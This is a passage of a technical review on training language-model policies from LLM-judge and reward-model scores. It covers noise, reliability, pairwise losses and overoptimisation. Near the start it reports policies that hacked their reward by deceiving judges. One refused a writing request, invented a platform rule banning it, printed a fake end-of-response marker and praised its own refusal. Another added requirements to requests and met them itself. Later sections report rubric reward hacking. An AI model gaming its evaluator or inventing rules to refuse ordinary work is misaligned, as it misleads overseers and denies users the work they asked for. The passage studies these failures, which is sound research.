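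With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training did not predict this difference:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did policies keep high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
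| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Yes |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet policies trained with it scored far higher under gpt-oss-120b than those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge and rubrics. The judge that learned to reason without copying gpt-oss-120b still led to reward hacking, so reasoning alone was not enough. Judges that reasoned less also did worse.

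However, the researchers read outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to get high scores by deceiving judges. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that platform rules banned writing of any kind. It then printed a marker suggesting that the response had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned this exact request. The researchers found the same strategy in more than 100 outputs that they checked.

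They had already written the judge's prompt to guard against such tricks. They revised it several more times to target this one, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4), but only 39.1 per cent on difficult prompts.

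Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on difficult prompts. It added requirements to the user's request and met them in its own answer, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as genuine. The policies based on the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

The policies trained with reasoning judges therefore still hacked the reward, using exploits that also worked on the gold-standard judge. One plausible explanation is that the small judges copied the weaknesses of gpt-oss-120b along with its reasoning, so a policy that fooled a small judge could also fool gpt-oss-120b. A developer who evaluated these policies only with language models would have concluded that training had succeeded.

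Score distillation on a fixed dataset gives a policy less opportunity to discover such tricks, because the scorer never scores the policy's new outputs. Bad answers with high scores in the dataset would still do harm. The KL penalty also limits how common a rare trick can become, but the limit depends on the scale of the scores. At $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 7.4 times the reference probability for scores from 0 to 1. For raw grades from 0 to 9, it is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million times, which offers almost no protection.

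### A single-token probability as a reward

The judge in Shen and colleagues' method reads a mathematics problem and a student model's full solution, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The reward comes from the probabilities of those two tokens:

$$r = \sigma\left(\frac{\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})}{\tau}\right).$$

At $\tau = 1$, the formula gives the usual yes-or-no score, $p(\text{yes})$. Setting the temperature $\tau$ to 2 lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.667, and setting it to 0.5 raises the same score to 0.941, so $\tau$ changes the gaps between scores. If the result is below a chosen threshold, the reward becomes zero, which removes the differences between solutions that the judge rates as probably wrong.

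The judge needs only one forward pass per solution, even when the solution has 10,000 tokens. Scoring takes so little compute that the judge can score fresh responses throughout training.

Shen and colleagues call their method distillation because a small model learns from a larger one, but they train the policy with reinforcement learning rather than a distillation loss. They use PPO for school-level problems and GRPO for competition problems. The same scores could serve as rewards in a pairwise squared-error loss, but Shen and colleagues do not test this.

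For competition problems, the student was Qwen3-0.6B and the judge Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the student's average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Training signal | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Known answers, 919 problems | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
| Judge, the same problems | 12.0% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Judge, about 15,000 problems | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
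| Known answers and judge | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

The judge's scores worked slightly better than known answers on the same problems, but each test has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence. The larger benefit came from using the judge on problems without known answers.

Training on the judge's scores alone was sometimes unstable. Shen and colleagues tried it on two small models that had been fine-tuned on SVAMP. Galactica-125M's accuracy rose from 37.4 to 44.5 per cent, but CodeGen-350M's fell sharply while its reward stayed high. Adding rewards for known answers on labelled problems prevented this collapse, although CodeGen then scored only 0.4 points higher than with known answers alone.

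### From judge to reward model to policy

A common way to use an expensive judge is to have it label a modest number of responses, train a reward model on those labels, and then use the reward model to train a policy. The reward model usually learns only which response in each pair the judge preferred. Zhou and colleagues designed RM-Distiller to take three more things from the judge:

- **Corrections.** The judge explains what is wrong with the rejected response and fixes it with as few changes as possible. If the response uses `L[0]` to get the last item of a Python list, the corrected version uses `L[-1]` and keeps the rest of the sentence. The two responses then have almost the same length and style, so the reward model has to learn from the content.
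- **Scores.** The judge scores the corrected response on the same scale as the rejected one, with the earlier score and its own explanation in view. This makes the difference between the two scores more consistent.
- **Text.** While learning to score, the reward model also learns to predict the judge's own answers to the prompts. This is meant to preserve its general knowledge of language.

To use the scores, RM-Distiller trains the reward model $r_\phi$ with squared error on the difference between the judge's scores $s$:

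$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big) - \big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big)^2.$$

This is the pairwise distillation loss, with the reward model's score in place of the policy's implicit reward. Training with this loss puts the reward model's scores in the same unit as the judge's, whereas the unit of a Bradley–Terry model's scores can depend on how long the model trained.

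A policy distilled from this reward model inherits the errors of both the judge and the reward model. If the judge's gap between A and B is 0.6 but the reward model learns a gap of 0.5, the policy's optimal probability of B at $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.731 instead of 0.769. The method also discards corrected pairs with small score differences, so the reward model trains on clearer examples but on fewer pairs of almost equally good responses.

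Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 prompts and added the parts of the method one at a time. Its accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Training | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| With score differences | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| With corrected responses too | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| With the judge's text too | 79.5% | 80.2% |
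| The teacher itself | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The full method closed about three-quarters of the gap between a reward model trained on labels and GPT-4o. It also needed less data. With 1,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the teacher, it reached 76.1 per cent, while training on labels alone reached 50.3 per cent, about the same as guessing.

The reward model relied less on style but still relied on it somewhat. On the hard cases in RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 13.6 to 32.2 per cent, still well below GPT-4o's 48.2 per cent. On EvalBiasBench, another test of superficial preferences, it rose from 30.0 to 57.5 per cent.

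The method can also adapt a reward model to a new area quickly. After training on 10,000 Arabic prompts, the small model ranked 85.4 per cent of Arabic test pairs correctly. The best general reward models in the comparison, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on at least 70,000 examples, reached 83.2 per cent.

Better reward models also produced better policies. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with three reinforcement learning methods on two sets of prompts. In all six combinations, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 1.9 to 2.7 points higher with RM-Distiller than with a reward model trained on labels. With PPO on one set of prompts, it rose from 14.3 to 16.9 per cent. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the evaluator, so some of this gain may reflect its own preferences. Zhou and colleagues also did not train a policy directly on GPT-4o's scores, so their experiments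 don't show how much accuracy is lost by using an intermediate reward model.

The two-step route makes most sense when a policy trains on fresh samples, since a small reward model can score millions of responses with little compute. With a fixed dataset, the judge can often score every response itself. A judge that writes 982 tokens per score would generate about 98 million tokens for 100,000 responses, but it would only need to do this once. Adding a reward model would reduce this computation but introduce another source of error.

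### Direct comparisons

Comparing a reward model with a judge directly would require distilling scores from each into the same policy, using the same responses and loss. The first version of *UNA* (2024) used both sources but did not make this comparison.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, taking its ratings of the responses in UltraFeedback. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and trained Mistral 7B on this fixed dataset, using squared error after a sigmoid. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 32.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 for DPO. Most of the improvement came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Accuracy there rose from 23.2 to 40.8 per cent. On an older set of six benchmarks, the policy scored only 0.1 points higher than KTO.

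The reward-model experiment used a different policy, Microsoft's small phi-1.5, trained on fresh responses scored by a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Its average on the first six benchmarks barely changed, from 21.9 to 21.7 per cent, but its average on the older set rose from 32.6 to 50.0 per cent. Because the starting model and the source of the responses also changed, these results cannot show whether GPT-4's ratings or the reward model's scores were better for training.

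Shen and colleagues made a closer comparison, although with reinforcement learning. They trained Galactica-125M with PPO on the same unlabelled problems, using either the Qwen3-8B judge or a reward model as the scorer. The reward model was based on Galactica-6.7B and trained on GSM8K to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

| Scorer | Correct rankings on GSM8K | Correct rankings on SVAMP | Trained policy's accuracy on GSM8K |
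|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 88.0% | 93.0% | 33.1% |
| Reward model | 87.5% | 80.5% | 33.0% |
| Both | – | – | 40.7% |

The reward model and the judge were equally useful on the kind of problem the reward model was trained on, but the reward model ranked solutions less accurately on SVAMP. Using both raised the policy's accuracy by more than 7 points, which suggests that they made different mistakes. In the experiments that started from a model fine-tuned on SVAMP, Galactica-125M collapsed when trained on the reward model's scores alone, but not when trained on the judge's scores. The judge was also a newer and somewhat larger model, so these differences may not come from its being a judge.

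None of these studies changes only the source of the scores while training with a distillation loss, so several conclusions about distillation rest on indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and score distillation have the same optimal policy, so a scorer's biases should affect both. But the reward hacking that Liu and colleagues observed depended on many rounds of newly sampled responses, usually without a KL penalty, and may be less severe with a fixed dataset. Their evidence for reasoning judges also comes from a single gold-standard judge, which the policies learned to exploit. Singh and colleagues measured ageing only in fine-tuned pairwise judges, so the claim that pointwise judges and reward models age similarly is an inference.

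An experiment to settle the question could have both a reward model and a judge score every response in one fixed dataset. Researchers would need to tune $\beta$ separately for each source or match the spread of the scores, because otherwise the experiment would partly compare penalty strengths. People or automatic correctness checks would also have to evaluate the policies, because another language model might share the judge's biases.

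## When a numeric score is good enough to train on

A distillation loss can be computed from any numbers in its accepted range, even meaningless ones. Before training, a developer can check whether the scores rank the responses to each prompt correctly, whether the gaps between scores are meaningful, how noisy the scores are, and how often they tie. Checking the scores on responses the policy writes after training requires a trial run. The checks on ranking, gaps and new responses also require reference grades for a few hundred responses, which can come from people, a correctness test or a much stronger judge.

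### Order within a prompt

People usually check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings across a whole dataset. Much of that correlation can come from differences between prompts, which score distillation does not use. If the judge and the human raters both give about 0.9 to every answer on easy prompts and about 0.1 to every answer on hard ones, the correlation will be high even if the judge ranks each prompt's answers at random.

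*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest score achieved 21 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice, a share Landesberg calls the recovery.

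Four of five judges tested on a shared set of 500 prompts also had modest correlations within prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The test subtracts each prompt's average from both the scores and the reference grades, then correlates what remains. Landesberg suggests that selecting responses becomes useful at a correlation of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide for distillation, because the experiments did not train a policy.

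The test responses should come from the training set. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, but did not make it better at separating similar answers. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where one model wrote all the responses, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2 per cent.

### Gaps that carry meaning

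One can test whether the size of a score gap is meaningful by grouping pairs by gap and measuring how often people prefer the higher-scoring response in each group. If they prefer it as often at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 0.6, the scores give little information beyond the ranking. If the win rate rises with the gap roughly as $\sigma(k \times \text{gap})$ for some constant $k$, multiplying the scores by $k$ puts them in Bradley–Terry units.

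With numeric reference grades, the developer can regress reference gaps on score gaps. Landesberg reports the reverse regression, in which GPT-5's score rose by 0.18 for each unit of the reference label within a prompt. The product of the two slopes is the square of the correlation, which is 0.267, so the slope the developer needs is $0.267^2/0.180 \approx 0.40$. A gap of 0.1 in the judge's scores predicts a gap of 0.04 in the labels. Distilling the raw scores would set target gaps that are 2.5 times too wide on average. Multiplying $\beta$ by 2.5 would correct this.

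Fitting a calibration curve to all the responses at once does not fix the gaps, because the curve mostly fits differences between prompts. Landesberg found that such curves raised the overall correlation by about 23 per cent but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

### Noise beside the gaps

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

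$$\text{score}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is a bias that depends on features of the response, such as its length, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

Suppose that the noise in each score is independent, with standard deviation $s$. The optimal policy changes the log-odds between two responses by $(r_1 - r_2)/\beta$. Subtracting two noisy scores multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$, and the division by $\beta$ then magnifies it. With $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.03$, the error in the target log-odds has a standard deviation of

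$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\, s}{\beta} = \frac{1.414 \times 0.1}{0.03} \approx 4.7.$$

An error of this size multiplies or divides the odds by about 110. In the running example, the gap of 0.6 gives target log-odds of 20, so noise is very unlikely to reverse the order of A and B. A gap of 0.1 gives target log-odds of 3.3, and noise reverses the order in 24 per cent of such pairs.

*UNA* used this value of $\beta$ with scores from 0 to 1 and used their logits as targets. Taking the logit makes every gap between scores at least four times as large, so the same noise causes an error of about 19 or more.

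Averaging several scores for each response reduces the error, and so does raising $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | 1 score | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.71 | 2.36 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Averaging reduces the noise without changing the true gap. With four scores per response, the chance of reversing a gap of 0.1 falls from 24 to 8 per cent, and with 16 it falls to 0.2 per cent. Raising $\beta$ instead shrinks the target and its error by the same factor, so 24 per cent of these pairs still have the wrong order, but each mistake moves the policy less.

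#### How much noise is too much

A simple model gives a threshold. Suppose that the true quality of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors are normal and independent of quality. The optimal policy for the noisy scores weights each response by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. This raises the average score by $(\tau^2 + s^2)/\beta$ but the average quality by only $\tau^2/\beta$. The share of the improvement that is real is the *reliability* of the scores,

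$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

The KL divergence from the reference is $(\tau^2 + s^2)/(2\beta^2)$. Subtracting $\beta$ times this from the gain in quality leaves

$$\frac{\tau^2 - s^2}{2\beta}.$$

If the noise is larger than the true differences, this quantity is negative for every $\beta$, and the policy is worse than the reference on the true objective. Training with $\beta/\rho$ instead of $\beta$ fixes this by treating part of each gap as noise. If the reliability $\rho$ is 0.5, this doubles $\beta$.

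In this model, the policy fits the error in every response's score. A real network averages errors over similar responses, so random noise should do less damage than it does in the model. Errors that similar responses share will not average out.

Scoring each response several times makes it possible to estimate reliability. The variance among scores of the same response estimates $s^2$. The variance among the average scores of different responses to one prompt, minus the noise left in those averages, estimates $\tau^2$. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* follows a convention from psychological testing that accepts a reliability above 0.7.

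#### What repeated scoring finds

Judges can be noisy enough to matter when training on their scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to score pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each. The average gaps between the paired responses were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. When the judges had to choose between the two responses, 13.6 per cent of their verdicts differed from the one the same judge gave most often for that pair.

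Yagubyan also computes an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability, across all prompts and responses. Differences between prompts count as signal in this measure, so it can overstate reliability within a prompt. In Landesberg's data, 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts.

A high rate of exact agreement can also hide unstable rankings and large jumps in score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each and gave 68.6 per cent of them the same score every time. But it placed the same outputs at the top in all three runs for only 41 per cent of tables, and its scores for a single output differed by as much as 25 points. Squared error is especially sensitive to occasional large jumps, so the median of repeated scores may be safer than the mean.

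A judge's agreement with itself also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on several datasets and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen 3 came close to 0.8 on one summarisation dataset. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.507 and Llama 3.1 reached 0.265.

Repeated scoring measures only $\varepsilon$. A reward model that always gives the same response the same score has no such noise but can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, concludes that repeating a judge "sharpens a biased estimate". Rewording the grading prompt exposes some of the remaining error. In Yagubyan's tests, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25 per cent of cases.

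### Enough distinct values

The test is to compare how often scores tie within a prompt with how often the reference grades tie. On Landesberg's 100-point scale, GPT-5 used only about 20 values, and 66.5 per cent of its pairs tied, compared with 16.1 per cent for the reference labels.

GPT-5 could detect a difference in many of these tied pairs when asked to compare the two responses directly. Among 3,662 tied pairs where the reference labels had a winner, it chose a response 97.9 per cent of the time, and 78.5 per cent of its choices matched the labels. Its answers can serve as soft labels if its confidence is calibrated. When GPT-5 was asked to state the probability that one response was better, its average calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for its token probabilities.

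Scores often tie at the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) asked language models to grade solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. The gpt-oss judges used most of the scale, while the scores of two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trains policies on scores from a checklist. Late in one run, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, which left no score gap for a distillation loss to use on those prompts. The developer needs a stricter checklist or harder prompts, because a finer scale would not separate responses that meet every criterion.

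### Responses the policy will write

A scorer can pass all these tests on the training data and still fail on the trained policy's responses. You can check this by training a trial policy briefly, sampling its answers to new prompts, and repeating the within-prompt ordering test on those samples. The highest-scoring samples deserve the most attention. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most.

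The policy's implicit reward also has to generalise. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by the language model's implicit reward. Both kinds start from the same six language models and train on the same preference data with the same loss.

The implicit models were usually less accurate when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, because they relied more on specific words. Raising the implicit reward of one response could leave the reward of a reworded version unchanged, or lower it. On new subjects, such as mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

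Razin and colleagues trained on preference labels, but their result suggests a check for distilled policies too. A practitioner can paraphrase some high-scoring and low-scoring responses, confirm that the scorer still ranks them the same way, and then test whether the policy's implicit reward does too.

### When pairwise losses beat pointwise ones

Scores may meet these conditions within each prompt and still have a different offset on every prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse when this makes it better to learn from score differences. They assume that the average score has the form

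$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x),$$

where the model being trained can represent $f$ but not necessarily $b$. The offset $b(x)$ can be any function of the prompt.

They compare squared error on single scores with squared error on the differences between responses to the same prompt. The data have $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ responses each, or $N = N_x N_a$ scores in total. If the learner chooses from a finite set of functions, the bounds on the error in score gaps are, leaving out logarithms and most constants:

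$$\text{pointwise: } 2\epsilon + \frac{F^2 + F R}{N_x} + \frac{v}{N}, \qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{v + F R}{N}.$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the scores, $F$ limits the size of the learner's outputs, $v$ is the noise variance, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest average squared error of any function in the set.

The $2\epsilon$ term in the pointwise bound does not shrink with more data, even when the offset is the only source of $\epsilon$. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the pointwise method keeps choosing a worse response however many prompts it is given, while the pairwise method almost always chooses correctly. The pairwise bound also improves more with extra responses per prompt. With $F = 1$, $R = 10$ and eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the $FR$ term is 0.01 for the pointwise method and 0.00125 for the pairwise one.

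For linear models, neither the pointwise nor the pairwise method is always better. The pairwise method removes the offset by subtraction, but it loses information when the responses to each prompt are too alike. Lee and colleagues simulated this with two kinds of response and eight responses per prompt, where each response had a 2 per cent chance of being the less common kind. Only about 15 per cent of prompts then contain both kinds, and the pairwise method can learn the difference between the kinds only from those prompts. The pointwise method can also compare responses across prompts, and it did better until the offset became large.

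They also trained linear scorers on the internal representations of 1,000 responses from Llama 3.2 3B to each of 1,000 prompts, using scores from three reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the pairwise method chose significantly better responses. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best available choice by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent for the three reward models. Most distillation datasets have two to ten responses per prompt, and the experiment gave no such clear result in that range.

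This analysis concerns models that predict scores. Policies also have an offset, $\beta \log Z(x)$, even if the scorer is consistent across prompts. The analysis does not cover DRO, which learns this offset, or QRPO, which computes it.

### DPO with rating information

If a dataset has both preference labels and ratings, training can use one to guard against mistakes in the other. Viano and colleagues derive RDPO by adding the rating $\hat r$ to the unknown reward $r$ behind the labels. The optimal policy becomes

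$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. With $m$ for the implicit reward difference and $\hat d$ for the rating of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat d\right).$$

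Their theorem assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, and that the class of policies includes the optimal one. The policy's shortfall is then at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{C \cdot \min\left(E_{\text{DPO}},\, E_{\hat r}\right)}.$$

$E_{\text{DPO}}$ is the error of learning from labels alone, $E_{\hat r}$ is the average squared error of the rating gaps, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class. Good ratings therefore improve the guarantee, which is no worse than DPO's even when the ratings are bad.

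This protection depends on setting $\beta_1 = \beta E_{\hat r}/E_{\text{DPO}}$, which requires knowing how wrong the ratings are. In practice, Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and reused the best, $\beta_1 = 0.1$, for the other models of similar size.

One experiment tested the effect of wrong ratings by swapping the two ratings in 10 or 30 per cent of the training pairs. Performance fell quickly as the number of swaps rose when $\beta_1$ was $1/40$, but hardly changed when it was $1/10$. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar pattern.

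The slope of the loss, $-\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat d - m\right)$, helps explain why a swap does limited damage. The slope is always negative, so a wrong rating changes how strongly the pair counts but never makes RDPO favour the rejected response. With $\beta = \beta_1 = 0.1$ and a rating gap of 2, the size of the slope at the start of training is 0.88 for a correct rating and 0.12 for a swapped one. Lowering $\beta_1$ to 1/40 reduces the swapped pair's slope to 0.0003, so the policy learns almost nothing from that pair.

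Squared-error distillation trains on the scores alone, with no separate label to correct a wrong one. If 30 per cent of otherwise similar pairs have their scores swapped, the average target gap shrinks to 40 per cent of its true size. If the swaps are concentrated in one kind of response, the policy learns the wrong order for that kind.

RDPO's reported advantage over DPO may also come partly from a weaker penalty. If the ratings match the true reward, RDPO's effective penalty is $\beta\beta_1/(\beta + \beta_1)$, or 0.05 at the chosen settings, whereas DPO used 0.1.

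ML-RDPO makes the stronger assumption that the errors in the rating gaps are purely random, with variance $V$, and independent of the preference label. A larger $V$ protects against random errors by moving the method towards DPO. The assumption fails if a judge consistently overrates long answers, or if one model supplies both the ratings and the labels.

### Pairs without a clear winner

Some pairs have no clear winner. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the two responses had equal scores in about 17 per cent of UltraFeedback's pairs. DPO still treats one of them as the winner, whereas a distillation loss sets the target gap between them to zero.

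Their method, direct reward distillation and policy optimisation (DRDO), combines a score term with a preference term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRDO}} = \big(r_1 - r_2 - (\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)\big)^2 - \alpha (1 - p_w)^\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The scores $r$ come from a reward model called the oracle. Here $\hat r$ is the output of an extra layer on the policy network, not the implicit reward. The squared term therefore affects the policy's probabilities only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share, while the second term acts on them directly. DRDO uses no reference policy. It resembles score distillation but has a different optimum.

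In the second term, $p_w$ is the sigmoid of the difference in log-probability, preferred response minus rejected. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor $(1 - p_w)^\gamma$ is 0.25 when the policy gives both responses the same probability and 0.01 when $p_w$ is 0.9. With DRDO, the policy therefore keeps learning from pairs whose responses it gives similar probabilities. But $p_w$ measures the policy's confidence, not the annotators', so the loss does not distinguish an ambiguous pair from a clear one that the policy has not yet learned.

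The denominator also has little effect for long responses, because their probabilities are tiny and $1 - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ is almost exactly 1. With whole-response probabilities, training on the second term is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, but with more weight on undecided pairs.

Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. GPT-4o chose between the summaries of two policies. DRDO's opponents were DPO and the ensemble distillation method of Fisch and colleagues:

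| Training pairs | Wins against DPO | Wins against ensemble distillation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Confident labels, dissimilar responses | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Unsure labels, similar responses | 79.8% | 79.0% |

DRDO won easily everywhere, but its lead was no larger on the unclear pairs it was designed for. Its margins were also smaller when each method was compared with human-written summaries, which beat DRDO's in 52.8 per cent of comparisons, ensemble distillation's in 54.4 per cent and DPO's in 58.5 per cent. In a test on only 40 prompts, a policy trained on the full loss beat one trained on the squared term alone in 90 per cent of comparisons, as expected if that term barely trains the policy to write.

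### Overoptimisation

A score can be useful on the reference policy's responses but harmful to a policy that optimizes it too strongly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reference policy writes three responses with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives 60 per cent of its weight to true quality and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has this feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest.

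These scores order the two common responses correctly, and a test on typical samples would rarely include the third. The optimal policy at different values of $\beta$ is:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the third response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.020 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.471 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.03 | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.633 |
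| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

The average score rises throughout, while true quality rises and then falls. The policy in every row is the exact optimum for its scores, so neither a better loss nor more training would help.

An imperfect score does not always produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error is harmless because it does not change any rankings. The damage depends on which responses the errors favour.

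#### Recent evidence

Two studies from 2026 tracked this pattern during training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score for the policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, Sonnet's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

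Yang and colleagues treat this divergence, not the distance between the two scores, as evidence of overoptimisation. A consistently too generous judge would shift its own curve up but would not make the other judge's curve turn down.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong judge during training. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76 to 83 per cent of criteria, and the strong one, gpt-oss-120b, on 92 per cent. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

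| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion and giving credit for a point the answer merely implied. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

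The strong judge did not fully solve the problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the policy trained with it, but judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

Policies trained on a fixed dataset can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation with DPO, IPO and a related method at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which offline methods degraded more than online ones.

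### Defences

Training should stop early, but the training score cannot show when, because it keeps rising. People or a stronger judge can grade samples at intervals, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns the criteria. In all four runs, the best checkpoint by this measure was within 100 steps of the panel's choice.

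**Use a stronger penalty.** In the three-response example, $\beta = 0.1$ gave much better answers than $\beta = 0.01$. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak where the data are thin. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + c(x).$$

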